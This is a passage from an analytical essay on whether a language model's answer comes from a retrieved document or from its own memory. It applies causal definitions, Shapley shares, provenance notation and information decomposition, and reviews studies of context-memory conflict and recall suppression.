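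The degree of responsibility is less helpful. Chockler and Halpern give Suzy, whose rock breaks the bottle, a degree of 1/2 and Billy 0. By analogy, the document gets 1/2 and memory 0, so the document has the same degree as in the symmetric case even though it is now the only cause. The 1/2 comes from setting M to 0, which is one change. Holding R at 0 instead requires no change, because R was already 0 in the run, and the formula then gives the document a degree of 1. To keep 1/2, we have to exclude the scenario in which the model holds the fact, has no document and still doesn't recall it. Chockler and Halpern consider a similar exclusion for the scenario in which Billy throws accurately and misses.

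A harder objection is that the same equations can describe cases on which people give opposite verdicts. In an example that Beckers takes from Hitchcock, a trainee assassin shoots the victim while a supervisor stands ready to shoot if the trainee loses his nerve. The supervisor shoots exactly when the trainee doesn't, just as recall happens exactly when there is no document, and it seems obvious that the trainee caused the death. Halpern discusses an engineer who flips a railway switch, sending a train down the right-hand of two tracks that rejoin further on. The train takes the left-hand track exactly when she doesn't flip the switch, so the equations match the assassins', but hardly anyone would say that flipping the switch caused the train to arrive.

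Halpern handles the train by ruling out abnormal scenes, such as one in which the switch points left and the train doesn't go left. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, had already concluded that causation must involve more than structural equations. A document that reads "The capital of France is Paris" is more like the trainee, because it supplies the answer as the trainee supplies the bullet. A document that only made the model stop recalling and guess from the wording of the question would be more like the switch, though the equations might be the same. The verdict that the document is the sole cause therefore depends on the content of the answer having come through C, which the equations leave out.

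### What the equations leave open

Substituting the equation for R into the equation for A gives A = C or (M and not C), which equals C or M in all four combinations of document and memory. No experiment that only adds or removes the two sources can distinguish the two models. Anyone could therefore add R to the simple model by defining it as "memory without a document", and the document would become the sole cause although the language model had not changed.

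Halpern does something similar with a forest fire that either lightning or a dropped match would have started. If he adds a variable for "match but no lightning", the lightning becomes the only cause. If he adds variables for "match only", "lightning only" and "both", each is a full cause even under the 2015 definition. He calls this dependence on the choice of variables a feature, since the choice shows what the modeller cares about. Halpern and Pearl had likewise argued that making causation relative to a model rightly shifts the debate to whether the model represents the situation well.

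That is reasonable when people are choosing what to care about, but someone who asks where "Paris" came from wants to know what happened in that run. Their account of equations as separate mechanisms provides a better criterion. R belongs in the model if it stands for something in the computation that a researcher could block or trigger without changing the document or the weights. If it is only a name for a combination of C and M, it adds no information about the source. Experiments would then be needed to find out whether documents actually suppress recall.

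The verdicts also depend on which values the variables can take. So far the document has been either present or absent. Suppose C can also be a document that names Lyon, and that the model follows the document whenever it conflicts with memory. Changing C to the Lyon document then changes the answer, so the original document is a but-for cause of "Paris", and Halpern proves that all three versions count every but-for cause as a cause. The 2005 version still counts memory as a cause too, because the answer depends on M when the document is absent, but under the 2015 version memory isn't even part of a cause. This is the case of the major and the sergeant, and Beckers reports that most people agree with the 2015 verdict.

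| What the model includes | 2005 definition | 2015 definition | NESS (Beckers's version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document and memory, either enough | each is a cause | only the pair | each is a cause |
| The document switches recall off | document | document | document |
| Memory switches reading off | memory | memory | memory |
| Separate variables for "document only", "memory only" and "both" | each is a cause | each is a cause | each is a cause |
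| The document may name another city, and wins conflicts | each is a cause | document | document |

In every row, the model answers "Paris" when both sources are present and would still do so with either one alone. The verdicts differ more between rows than between columns.

### The probability that the document was needed

Pearl also defined three *probabilities of causation*, which suit a system that answers with some probability. For the document they are as follows:

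- The probability of necessity (PN): given that the document was present and the model answered "Paris", how probable is it that the model would not have answered "Paris" without the document?
- The probability of sufficiency (PS): given that the document was absent and the model did not answer "Paris", how probable is it that it would have done so with the document?
- The probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS): how probable is it that the model would answer "Paris" with the document and would not without it?

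Each compares a run that happened with one that didn't, so averages over many runs don't generally determine its value. *Probabilities of Causation* (2013) derives limits on all three under exogeneity, and exact values if monotonicity also holds. *Exogeneity* means that whether the document is present is unrelated to how the model would respond with or without it. This holds when an experimenter adds and deletes documents at will, but it probably fails in the logs of a deployed system, where a retriever is more likely to find a page about a famous fact, which the model is also more likely to know. *Monotonicity* means that the document never prevents the answer, so no run would have given "Paris" without it and something else with it.

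In the earlier invented example, a model that has the fact in memory gives "Paris" with probability 0.98 with the document and 0.90 without it. Under both assumptions,

PNS = 0.98 − 0.90 = 0.08

PN = 0.08 / 0.98 ≈ 0.08

PS = 0.08 / (1 − 0.90) = 0.80

So the document was needed in about 8% of the runs in which it was present and the model answered "Paris". Adding the document would have corrected 80% of the runs in which it was absent and the model failed to say "Paris". That 0.80 applies only to runs that went wrong, so it is not the chance that the document produced the answer in a run that went right. PN also depends heavily on the model's memory. For a model without the fact, the earlier probabilities were 0.97 with the document and 0.02 without it, so the same document's PN is 0.95 / 0.97, or about 0.98.

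If monotonicity fails, PN lies between 0.08 and 0.10 and PS between 0.80 and 1. In a language model, this uncertainty comes from how tokens are sampled. A program can sample a token by drawing a number between 0 and 1 and picking the token whose slice of that range contains it. Suppose the slice for "Paris" runs from 0 to 0.98 with the document and from 0 to 0.90 without it. Then every number that gives "Paris" without the document also gives it with the document, so monotonicity holds and PN and PS take their exact values. If the slice without the document runs from 0.10 to 1 instead, numbers above 0.98 give "Paris" only when the document is absent, and both PN and PS rise to the top of their ranges. The order in which a program lists its tokens would thus change PN and PS, although it has nothing to do with reading or remembering.

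One could also give the second run a fresh random number. PN is then the chance that the model fails without the document, 0.10, and PS is 0.98. *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026) uses a weaker form of monotonicity that suits this approach, in which the document never lowers the *probability* of the answer. A researcher can easily check this for a single question by comparing the model's probabilities with and without the document. PN hardly depends on these choices here, and it is the more relevant number for a run that has already produced "Paris".

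PN is a probabilistic but-for test, so it has the same weakness. The model in which recall runs alongside reading and the model in which the document switches recall off could have the same four probabilities. PN for the document would then be 0.08 in both, although the document is one of two causes in the first and the only cause in the second.

### Combining the two approaches

Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, try to remove this weakness. In their example, a bank rejects all women and checks the credit scores of men. It rejects a loan application from Alice, who has bad credit. Neither a better score nor a different gender alone would have changed the outcome, so neither is a but-for cause. Their equations have the same form as the recall model, with gender in place of the document, bad credit in place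 of memory and a failed credit check in place of recall. If we hold fixed that Alice never failed a check, she would have got the loan as a man, so her gender was the cause. The probabilities of necessity and sufficiency give her credit score a share comparable to her gender's, although the bank never looked at her score.

Probabilistic causal impact gives each candidate cause a score instead of a yes or no. Like Pearl's probabilities, it combines necessity and sufficiency, but it computes them while holding various sets of other variables at their actual values, then averages over those sets. A simplified count for necessity illustrates this. In the recall model, there are four ways to hold the other variables fixed when we change the document: none of them, M, R, or both. The answer depends on the document in the two that include R, so with equal weights the document scores 2 out of 4,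 while memory scores 0 out of 4. In A = C or M, the document and memory both score 0 when we change them one at a time, because the answer changes only when we change both. The full method also includes such joint changes.

Urbaniak and colleagues found that the scores agreed with actual-causation analysis in ten checks with small artificial models, including cases of overdetermination and preemption. They also proved that, under certain conditions, a score is positive exactly when the candidate is an actual cause in Halpern's sense. But the analyst chooses the weights, and a score of 0.5 can be interpreted only relative to them. The method also needs a causal model that supports simulated interventions, and for "Paris" that model must already include recall from memory.

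Halpern and Pass (2025), in *Causality Without Causal Models*, reach a similar point without equations. They restate the 2015 definition as the but-for test conditional on some other fact that is true of the actual situation. For example, given that the model did not recall the capital in this run, it would not have answered "Paris" without the document. They treat a causal claim as relative to a language for stating such facts, and someone with no way to describe recall could not state this fact.

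*Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) proposes another definition, meant to cover both random and deterministic systems. One event is an actual cause of another if the second depends on the first in some structural simplification of the true model. The paper bases this definition on the use of causal claims in learning how a system works. Here too, the verdict depends on a true model that somebody has to supply.

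### Does disagreement mean there is no answer?

A sceptic could argue that if experts can't agree on what "cause" means, nobody can be wrong about which source caused the answer "Paris". The literature offers plenty of support for this view. Beckers counts dozens of papers that try to improve on Pearl's original definition, mostly by finding an example that an earlier version gets wrong and adjusting the definition to fit. He thinks this can't produce a consensus, because there are too many examples and even more intuitions about them. Halpern says he knows no convincing way to show that a definition is "right", and hopes only to show that it is useful. *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) mentions researchers who have given up looking for a single definition and argue for several.

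In the table above, the definitions disagree about A = C or M only over whether to call each source a cause or part of one. They agree on every fact about the case, including that either source is enough and that removing both loses the answer. When the causal model includes a real switch between reading and recall, they all name the same source. Most of the variation in the verdicts therefore comes from leaving out what happened inside the run, and adding that detail would remove it. The exception is the document that wins conflicts, where the definitions disagree about memory even when the equation is fully specified, and only a choice between definitions can settle it.

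More detail won't always single out one source, though. In symmetric overdetermination, a complete description of the run would show only that reading and recall each contributed enough to produce the answer. There is then no answer to which one it was, because it wasn't only one, but we can still say that the document contributed.

That detail is hard to get in practice. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (Strobel, Azeem and Leue, 2026) applies the 2015 definition to small neural networks whose inputs affect one another. Its program found every smallest cause in systems of up to 28 yes/no variables, with a three-minute limit per case. In 68.7% of cases there was more than one. In a case study on US food assistance, ignoring the links between inputs more than doubled the median number of reported causes, and 14.9% of the reported causes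 were spurious according to the paper's model of those links.

In that work, the possible causes are the network's inputs, and the network is a fixed equation that turns them into a prediction. A retrieved document could be such an input, but memory is in the weights, so it is part of the equation rather than an input. To apply the definition to "Paris", a researcher has to choose a few variables inside the network to represent reading and recall, and show that changing them affects the answer as the equations predict.

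## Why does the label "mixed" cover so many different cases?

The label "mixed" can mean at least six different things. It can seem like a cautious compromise when nobody can tell whether the answer "Paris" came from the document or from the model's memory.

| What "mixed" means | Example |
|---|---|
| Either source sufficed | The document reads "The capital of France is Paris", and the model also answers Paris without it |
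| The model needed both sources | The document places Z-man's birth on earth, and the model remembers that the earth is spherical |
| Each source raised the probability | The document has a damaged word, "Par–", and the model vaguely remembers that diplomats signed the treaty in Paris |
| Different words came from different sources | The document gives an aircraft's number of engines, and the model adds the number of passengers from memory |
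| Repeated samples differed | The document names Tokyo, and the model answers Tokyo in 60 samples and Paris in 40 |
| The evidence was inconclusive | A researcher deleted the document, the answer stayed the same, and she has run no other test |

An answer that either source could have produced alone is almost the opposite of an answer that needed both. The model still answers "Paris" if the document is deleted, but without the passage about Z-man's birthplace it can't work out the shape of his planet. The weaker claim that each source raised the answer's probability is true in both cases, and also in the treaty case, where neither source settles the question.

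Tao, Hiatt and colleagues (2024), in *When Context Leads but Parametric Memory Follows in Large Language Models*, studied answers whose parts seem to come from different sources. They gave nine models between 2 and 50 short sentences from a Wikipedia article, asked them to describe the topic, and split each response into single facts. They counted a fact as contextual if the supplied sentences entailed it, and as parametric otherwise. In one example, GPT-4o read that the Boeing 717 is a twin-engine jet airliner and added that it can carry up to 117 passengers. With 30 or more sentences in the prompt, about two-thirds of the facts were contextual on average.

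Entailment shows that the document supports a fact, not that the model got the fact from it, so we can't conclude that two-thirds of each answer came from the document. On the five topics where Tao and colleagues checked, the models' descriptions closely resembled the supplied text even when the models weren't given it, so many of the contextual facts may be redundant cases. About 10% of the facts had scores in an ambiguous middle range, and the totals count these on one side or the other.

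When repeated samples differ, each run may have used only one source. Each "Tokyo" came from the document and each "Paris" presumably from memory, so only the collection of answers is mixed. The same can happen across questions. In *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026) gave models that accept text and images a film's plot summary and its poster, and asked for the film's genres. They call this a "mixed" task because the input that settles the genres changes from film to film, though a single input might be decisive for any one film.

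Finally, "mixed" may describe the researcher's evidence rather than the answer. *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined* (Behnam, 2026) shows that such evidence can stay inconclusive no matter how much of it there is. The paper is about agents that store notes and retrieve some of them for each task. Suppose an agent always retrieves two notes, it succeeds 80% of the time, and the effects of the notes add up. Each note might add 40 percentage points to a success rate of zero, or each might add 10 points to the 60% that the model would achieve with no notes. The agent's records fit both possibilities, and more tasks don't help, because each of them also involves two notes. Behnam proves that if the agent retrieves the same number of notes for every task, its records cannot determine the value of any note.

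The same argument applies to a RAG system that adds five passages to every prompt. We can't tell from its logs how much the passages add to what the model could answer from memory. Behnam's method reports "undetermined" for such values, where an ordinary statistical fit would produce a number anyway. "Undetermined" means we can't tell how much each source contributed, which is different from finding that half the answer came from the document and half from memory. Varying what the agent retrieves can help. On one pooled test set, it raised the share of notes with a determined value from 0.1% to 79.7% but lowered accuracy by 2.6 points.

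### How the cases multiply

A sufficiency pattern lists, for one short answer, whether each combination of sources would produce it. The number of possible patterns grows quickly with the number of sources, even without the complications of sampling, long answers and poor evidence. This is true even if we assume that the model doesn't give the answer with no sources, that it does with all of them, and that adding a source never removes the answer.

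When the sources are one document and the model's memory, there are four patterns: the document alone suffices, memory alone suffices, either suffices, or the model needs both. The last two are "mixed". With two passages and memory there are 18 patterns, and 15 of them involve more than one source. In the Z-man example, one passage might give his birthplace, another might give the shape of the earth, and the model might also remember that shape. The model then needs the birthplace passage and either the other passage or its memory. On another question, the model might be able to answer either from memory or by combining the two passages. A cautious model might give a date only when at least two of the three sources agree on it.

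Mathematicians call these patterns monotone Boolean functions. They take yes-or-no inputs, return yes or no, and never switch from yes to no when an input changes from no to yes. The Dedekind numbers count them, and *Divisibility properties of Dedekind numbers* (Pawelski and Szepietowski, 2023) and *A computation of the ninth Dedekind Number* (Jäkel, 2023) both list the values in the table below. Two functions must be subtracted from each total, because one always returns yes, even with no sources, and the other always returns no.

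| Sources | Dedekind number | Sufficiency patterns | Patterns with more than one source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 20 | 18 | 15 |
| 4 | 168 | 166 | 162 |
| 5 | 7,581 | 7,579 | 7,574 |
| 6 | 7,828,354 | 7,828,352 | 7,828,346 |

Five retrieved passages and memory make six sources, which is an ordinary number. With eight passages and memory, the number of possible cases has 42 digits, and mathematicians did not calculate it until 2023.

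Most of these patterns will never occur in practice. If no question requires combining sources, each source either suffices alone or contributes nothing, and only 63 patterns remain for six sources. If questions can require combining sources but we ignore which passage is which, at least 65,000 patterns remain, because there are only 120 ways to reorder five passages. Pawelski and Szepietowski give a smaller count of 16,353 functions of six inputs, but they treat all six as interchangeable, which would remove the distinction between memory and the passages.

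Assuming that sources never remove an answer reduces the number of possible patterns when there are three or more sources. With two, the other two conditions already guarantee it. With three, a passage naming Tokyo could stop a model from giving an answer that another passage supports. Without the assumption, there are 64 patterns for three sources and about 4.6 quintillion for six. Finding the right pattern for a single question with six sources means testing 64 combinations of sources, half of which require a model that lacks the fact.

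### Equal shares from opposite cases

Instead of a label, a researcher might report how much of the answer to credit to each source. The usual method is the Shapley value, which comes from game theory. It averages what a source adds over every order in which the sources could be added. In the earlier invented example, the document adds 0.95 to the probability of "Paris" if it comes first and 0.08 if it comes after memory, so its share is 0.515. Memory adds 0.88 if it comes first and 0.01 if it comes after the document, so its share is 0.445. The two shares add up to the total gain of 0.96.

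The next table compares that example with two more invented ones.

| Case | Neither source | Document alone | Memory alone | Both | Document's share | Memory's share | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either source suffices | 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.515 | 0.445 | −0.87 |
| The effects add up | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0 |
| The model needs both | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.48 | 0.48 | +0.90 |

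The shares are nearly the same in all three rows, although the sources behave very differently. When the model needs both, each source adds 0.03 if it arrives first and 0.93 if it arrives second, so the average is again 0.48. An equivalent formula, which Behnam uses, makes the reason clearer by giving each source what it adds alone plus half the interaction. When either source suffices, the document adds 0.95 alone and loses half of the 0.87 overlap, which gives 0.95 − 0.87/2 = 0.515. When the model needs both, the document adds only 0.03 alone but gets half of the 0.90 joint effect, which gives 0.03 + 0.90/2 = 0.48.

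The sign of the interaction separates the extreme cases well. The interaction is strongly negative when the sources are substitutes and strongly positive when each is useless without the other. The sign is less reliable in between. Suppose the probability of an answer is 1% with no source, 10% with either one alone and 40% with both. The interaction is 0.40 − 0.10 − 0.10 + 0.01 = +0.21, which suggests that the sources help each other. But each source alone multiplies the odds by 11, so independent effects would multiply them by 121. Both together multiply them by only 66, which suggests overlap. The sign depends on whether we use probabilities or odds, and no fact about the model makes either scale the right one.

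With three sources, the sign of the interaction can fail to show whether any one source is enough or the model needs all three. The three-way interaction is the value with all three sources, minus the values for the pairs, plus the values for single sources, minus the value for none. This is 1 − 3 + 3 − 0 = 1 if any one source gives the answer, and 1 − 0 + 0 − 0 = 1 if the model needs all three. The Shapley shares are also identical, at one third each. Only the interactions between pairs differ. Each is −1 when any source is enough and 0 when the model needs all three. Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, found the same problem in information theory, where three perfect copies of a signal and a puzzle that needs all three clues both have an interaction of +1 bit.

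### The EITHER/BOTH rule

Javadov and colleagues separate the two-source cases by running a model on a plot summary and a poster together, then on each one alone, and checking which inputs are enough to reproduce the joint answer. Each of the four possible results has its own label: TEXT if only the plot summary is enough, IMAGE if only the poster is, EITHER if each is enough alone, and BOTH if neither is.

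Across ten models, the film answers were 25.5% TEXT, 16.9% IMAGE, 19.6% EITHER and 38.0% BOTH. A single "mixed" label would have combined the last two categories, 57.6% of the answers, although only about two-thirds of that group depended on having both inputs.

The label EITHER still doesn't identify which source the model used. One task used driving questions with six camera views, and its annotations identify the view that supports each answer. When Javadov and colleagues split the views into two halves, 59.3% of the answers were labelled EITHER because each half alone reproduced the answer from all six views. The rule also doesn't include a run with neither input, so a model that ignored its input and gave the same answer to every question would be labelled EITHER every time.

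BOTH is a leftover category. It includes answers that the model worked out by combining its inputs, but also answers that changed for trivial reasons. For example, film genres have to match exactly, so one extra genre makes two answers count as different. Looser matching lowered a related measure, the median rate at which answers changed when a missing input was restored, from 70.1% to 62.9%. The rule also records only one run per condition, so it cannot show changes in probability or how stable an answer is.

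An experimenter can withhold the document but not the model's memory, and so can apply only half of the rule. If the closed-book answer matches the open-book answer, the label could be EITHER or memory alone. If the answers differ, it could be BOTH or document alone. Telling the two labels in each pair apart requires a stand-in for a model without the fact.

### Sums and products

Databases have a similar problem, since a query may return a row because several stored facts each imply it or because the query combines those facts. In 2007 Todd Green, Gregory Karvounarakis and Val Tannen introduced provenance semirings, which attach a symbol to each stored fact and combine the symbols as the query runs. *Provenance for Aggregate Queries* (2011) explains the notation, in which a plus sign marks alternative uses of the data, a multiplication sign marks joint use, 0 stands for absent data, and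 1 stands for data that is always available.

If D is the document and M is the model's memory, D + M represents an answer that either would give, and D · M represents an answer that needs both. When the document is missing, D is 0, so D + M becomes M and the model can still answer, while D · M becomes 0 and it can't. Some answers combine the two forms. If B is the passage with Z-man's birthplace and S is the passage with the shape of the earth, the answer is B · (S + M), or B · S + B · M, so there are two routes to it and both need B.

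*Provenance Analysis for Logic and Games* (2019) lists other questions that we can answer from a single expression, including the number of ways to reach a result, the lowest cost of reaching it, and the security clearance a reader needs if some of the facts are confidential. Suppose the document is secret and the model's memory is not. A reader needs no clearance for D + M, because memory alone gives the answer, but needs secret clearance for D · M.

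*Automating the Analysis and Improvement of Dynamic Programming Algorithms* (2026) describes two versions of the notation that keep less detail. The *why* version records the combinations of facts behind a result, so D + M becomes {D}, {M} and D · M becomes {D, M}. The *lineage* version merges the facts into one set whether the query used them jointly or as alternatives, so both expressions become {D, M}. Merging them this way is the database equivalent of calling an answer "mixed". The full expressions keep more detail than either version because they also count how many times a derivation used each fact. *Query By Provenance* (2016) points out that the *why* version loses this count.

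The notation describes which routes to the answer were available, not which of them produced it. For queries in Datalog, a language of if-then rules, *Semiring Provenance for Lightweight Description Logics* (2023) defines provenance as a sum over all derivations. D + M is therefore the right expression whether the model both read "Paris" in the document and recalled it from memory, or only read it.

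The notation has two further limits for language models. *Provenance Analysis for Logic and Games* notes that the approach was largely confined to positive queries, in which extra data never removes a result, so the basic notation cannot express a Tokyo document that suppresses "Paris". Later work adds a kind of subtraction called monus, as in *Provenance of HAVING Queries in Semirings with Monus* (2026). The second limit is harder to remove. A database has a written query, and its rules determine the expression. *Revisiting Semiring Provenance for Datalog* (2022) states formally that separate rules that each lead from one fact to the goal produce a sum, and one rule that requires all the facts produces a product. A language model has no such rules to inspect, so a researcher would have to work out the expression by running the model with different sources. The notation would therefore be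 a good way to write down the results of removal tests but could not replace the tests.

### Redundant and synergistic information

Williams and Beer developed partial information decomposition to separate overlap from joint effects. It starts from mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, on average. The information that two sources provide about an answer can be *redundant* (either source alone provides it), *unique* (only one source provides it), or *synergistic* (only the two together provide it). If two sources are copies of the same coin toss, they provide one redundant bit about it. If the answer is "yes" when exactly one of two coins lands heads, neither coin alone provides any information, but together they provide one synergistic bit.

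One answer can involve redundant, unique and synergistic information at once. In an example with the same structure as one of Williams and Beer's, the answer is equally likely to be Paris, Lyon or Marseille. The document reveals only whether it is Paris, and memory reveals only whether it is Lyon. Each provides 0.92 bits, and together they provide all 1.58 bits. On Williams and Beer's measure, 0.58 bits are redundant, a third of a bit is unique to each source, and another third of a bit is synergistic. The usual interaction, synergy minus redundancy, would be −0.25 bits, making it look as if the sources merely overlapped. In another of their examples, half a bit of redundancy cancels half a bit of synergy, so the interaction is zero.

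However, Gutknecht, Makkeh and Wibral (2023) explain in *From Babel to Boole* that mutual information gives only three equations for the decomposition's four unknown quantities. In the example with three cities, the equations fix only the difference between redundancy and synergy. If no quantity can be negative, the redundancy could be anything from 0.25 to 0.92 bits. Researchers therefore have to choose a definition of redundancy, or of one of the other quantities, and they have proposed many.

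With more sources, the number of parts in the decomposition still equals the number of sufficiency patterns, and Williams and Beer list the same counts of 4, 18, 166 and 7,579. Gutknecht and colleagues show that the counts match because each part is the information that certain combinations of sources provide and others don't, and a monotone Boolean function describes which combinations provide it.

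Mutual information is an average over many cases, so it is of little use for studying a single answer. It is zero in one run because the weights and the document are fixed. A researcher would need a collection of runs across which the document and the model's knowledge vary.

The decomposition can describe what the sources contain without describing what a model gets from them. One of Javadov and colleagues' tasks posed the same problems as text and as pictures, so the two versions were fully redundant by construction. Yet on problems about the maximum flow through a network, only 54.6% of the models' answers were EITHER, and 10.9% were BOTH. Using the model's own answers as the target would help, but it would still measure a statistical relation. When two sources always agree, that relation is the same whichever one the model uses.

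### When a graded share is enough

For dividing credit, it is reasonable to treat most of these distinctions as academic and report only the Shapley shares, such as "54% document, 46% memory" for the answer "Paris". Suppose a search company pays publishers according to how much their pages improve its answers. Shapley shares add up to the whole improvement, and contributors who play the same role get the same amount. It seems fair for two equal contributors to split the payment evenly, whether either page alone would have been enough or both were needed.

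Even so, the company would need a rule about copies. If either a page or the model's memory is enough to produce the answer, each gets half. If the publisher posts the page twice and the system retrieves both copies, there are three such sources and each gets a third, so the publisher's share rises from half to two-thirds.

When the effects of the sources add up, a share is also enough to predict what an intervention would do. In the row of the earlier table for this case, the document's share is 0.48, and removing the document lowers the probability by 0.48 whether or not memory is present.

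A document's share does not predict the effect of deleting it when the interaction between the document and the model's memory is large. Deleting the document lowers the probability of the answer by 0.08 if either source suffices and by 0.93 if the model needs both, yet the document's share is slightly higher in the first case. An operator who deletes every page with a low share could remove several copies of the same fact at once and lose the answer. If a court orders a company to withdraw a page, the company will want to know whether the model can still give out its contents. With these figures, the probability that it will is 0.90 if either source suffices and 0.05 if the model needs both, and the shares do not show this difference.

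Shares are no better at showing where an answer came from. If the document stopped the model from recalling "Paris", memory would have contributed nothing to the answer but could still get a share of 0.445.

With two sources, the simplest remedy is to report all four probabilities, because readers can calculate the shares and the interaction from them but can't work backwards from those to the probabilities. With six sources, there are 64 probabilities. Reporting the six shares and the 15 interactions between pairs, measured with the other sources absent, would be a manageable compromise, but it wouldn't distinguish some cases, such as an answer that needs three passages at once and one where each of the three passages independently adds a third of the probability.

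## Does a correct closed-book answer show that memory was used?

If a model still answers "Paris" after an analyst deletes the document, this suggests that its memory can produce the answer, but it doesn't show that memory produced the answer when the document was there.

A correct closed-book answer shows that the model used memory when it also had the document only if we assume that a model uses whatever it has in memory. Without that assumption, the closed-book run shows only that memory could have produced the answer. Someone who knows a friend's phone number by heart may still read it off a screen, and reciting it later doesn't show that she ignored the screen.

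If the document switches recall off, as in one of the earlier models, the analyst causes the recall by deleting the document. The closed-book run would give the same result if reading and recall ran side by side, so it can't distinguish the two cases.

The open-book and closed-book runs share the same weights but are different computations. Each layer represents a token as a list of numbers that depends on that token and the ones before it. If the document comes before the question, the word "France" in the question has a different representation in the open-book run than in the closed-book run, and the rest of the computation uses that different representation.

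A label in recent work invites the same inference. Astaraki, Arshi Saloot and colleagues (2026), in *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence*, tested eleven models on 1,186 chemistry questions with no documents, with all the passages needed, and with a search loop of up to five steps. Their chart puts every question that a model answered correctly without documents under "Parametric Memory Wins", and describes its categories as the necessary conditions for success. But memory isn't necessary for a question that the model can also answer from the passages. The label correctly shows that memory would have been enough, but not whether the model used it when it had the passages.

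### Facts the models knew but did not use

Abbas and colleagues measured how often a model's closed-book knowledge matches the source of its answer. They used value substitution, putting a false value, usually a year, into the retrieved passages. They attributed the claim to the document if the model gave the false value and to memory if it kept the original. They also checked whether the model could produce the original value without any passages. The results for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, are below, with the bottom-row counts calculated from their percentages.

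| | Kept the original value ("memory") | Followed the edited passages ("document") | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Produced the value closed-book** | 29 | 191 | 220 |
| **Did not produce it closed-book** | 6 | 199 | 205 |

The model had the original value in memory for 220 claims, but gave it for only 29 of them (13.2%) when the passages contained a different value. It gave the original value for 2.9% of the claims where that value was not in memory.

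A correct closed-book answer is some evidence that memory was used. Of the 425 claims, 35 (8.2%) were labelled "memory" and the other 390 "document". The model answered 83% of the memory-labelled claims correctly closed-book (29 of 35), compared with 49% of the document-labelled ones (191 of 390), a likelihood ratio of about 1.7. By Bayes' rule, a closed-book success therefore raises the probability of a "memory" label from 8.2% to 13.2% (29 of 220). With so few memory-labelled claims, the true likelihood ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 2.0.

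The ratio is low because the model also gave correct closed-book answers on about half of the claims where it followed the document. Even if it had answered all 35 memory-labelled claims correctly closed-book, the ratio would have been only about 2.0, and the probability of memory would have risen to 15.5%. With the actual ratio, an analyst with no prior view, who started at 50%, would raise the probability of memory to 63%.

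The closed-book check is a less accurate rule for labelling sources than ignoring memory altogether. Labelling a claim "memory" when the model passed the check and "document" when it failed would mislabel 197 of the 425 claims (46%), while labelling every claim "document" would mislabel 35 (8%).

Abbas and colleagues also tested a graded version of the check, a detector that compares how uncertain the model is at the disputed value with and without the passages. They scored it by AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen memory-labelled claim a more memory-like score than a randomly chosen document-labelled one. The detector scored 0.776 over all the claims. The plain yes-or-no check would score about 0.67, and guessing would score 0.5.

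The detector scored 0.812 on claims the model didn't know, though only six of those were memory-labelled. On claims the model did know, it scored 0.651, ranking about two pairs in three correctly. The known claims are the relevant ones here because, before anyone edited the passages, the passage and the model's memory were each sufficient for the answer. Abbas and colleagues conclude that their detector measures what the model knew rather than what it used. Consistent with this, similar measurements taken only with the passages present were no better than chance on five of their six models.

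Larger, newer models can be even more inclined to follow a document. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* put a single false sentence before each of 450 questions about subjects of varying fame. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the sentence 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. For the 150 most famous subjects, whose facts the models are most likely to know, four of the five models tested still followed it at least 94% of the time, and Llama 4 Maverick followed it 72% of the time.

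All of these figures come from conflict cases, so none of them directly measures a redundant run. When the model repeated a false year from the passages, the remembered year clearly didn't determine the answer, but if the passages give the true year, the model might read it, recall it or do both. The 29 claims that kept their original value don't prove that memory produced them in the unedited run either, because, as Abbas and colleagues acknowledge, a model might use a passage and still keep its answer when the passage is edited.

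A defender of the closed-book inference could therefore say that the model answers from memory when memory and the document agree, and from the document when they disagree. This is possible, but the model would then be using the document to check its memory, as in the case described earlier, so "it came from memory" would still be an incomplete explanation.

### How documents can suppress recall

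A model might not use a fact it knows because other text in the prompt, even irrelevant text, can suppress recall. *Understanding the Interplay between Parametric and Contextual Knowledge for Large Language Models* tested this in 2024 with questions that each model had already answered correctly. The experimenters asked them again with one to four irrelevant documents added, and told the model to combine the information with its own knowledge. The questions were multiple choice, with "unknown" as an option.

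On one set of factual questions, GPT-4o chose "unknown" 50% of the time, Llama 3.1-70B 55% and Qwen 2-7B 81%, although all three had previously answered questions about the same facts correctly. Instructing the models to state their own knowledge first reduced the rate to below 5% for all six models, so the facts were still in the weights and the models hadn't used them. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, chose "unknown" only 6% of the time even without that instruction, so the effect already varied a lot in 2024. The paper's often-repeated figure, that models ignored their own knowledge in more than 60% of cases, applies only to its scientific questions.

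A relevant document could also lead to a wrong answer. The paper examined 200 questions about invented species that Llama 3.1-70B answered correctly with no document and wrongly with a relevant one. Without a document, the model could guess the traits of a "dogcat" from the name. With one, it relied on the document and the answer options in 93.5% of the cases, and even responded that there was too little information.

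The same paper briefly tested redundant cases, and the three models tested answered 93% to 99% of single-fact questions correctly. The paper left these results out of its main analysis, partly because it is hard to tell which source a model used when both are available. High accuracy can't show that a model recalled the answer, because the model could still get it from the document if the document suppressed recall.

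Suppression is therefore easiest to see when the retrieved text leads the model to a wrong answer. Astaraki and colleagues counted how often a model answered a question correctly without documents and then got it wrong with the search loop. This happened to an average of 6.7% of the questions first answered correctly, ranging from 2.7% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 14.1% for Mistral Large. Their system told the model to answer strictly from the retrieved passages, which would encourage this. The measure misses every case where the documents suppressed recall but supplied the right answer. It may also include questions the model would have got wrong on a second closed-book attempt.

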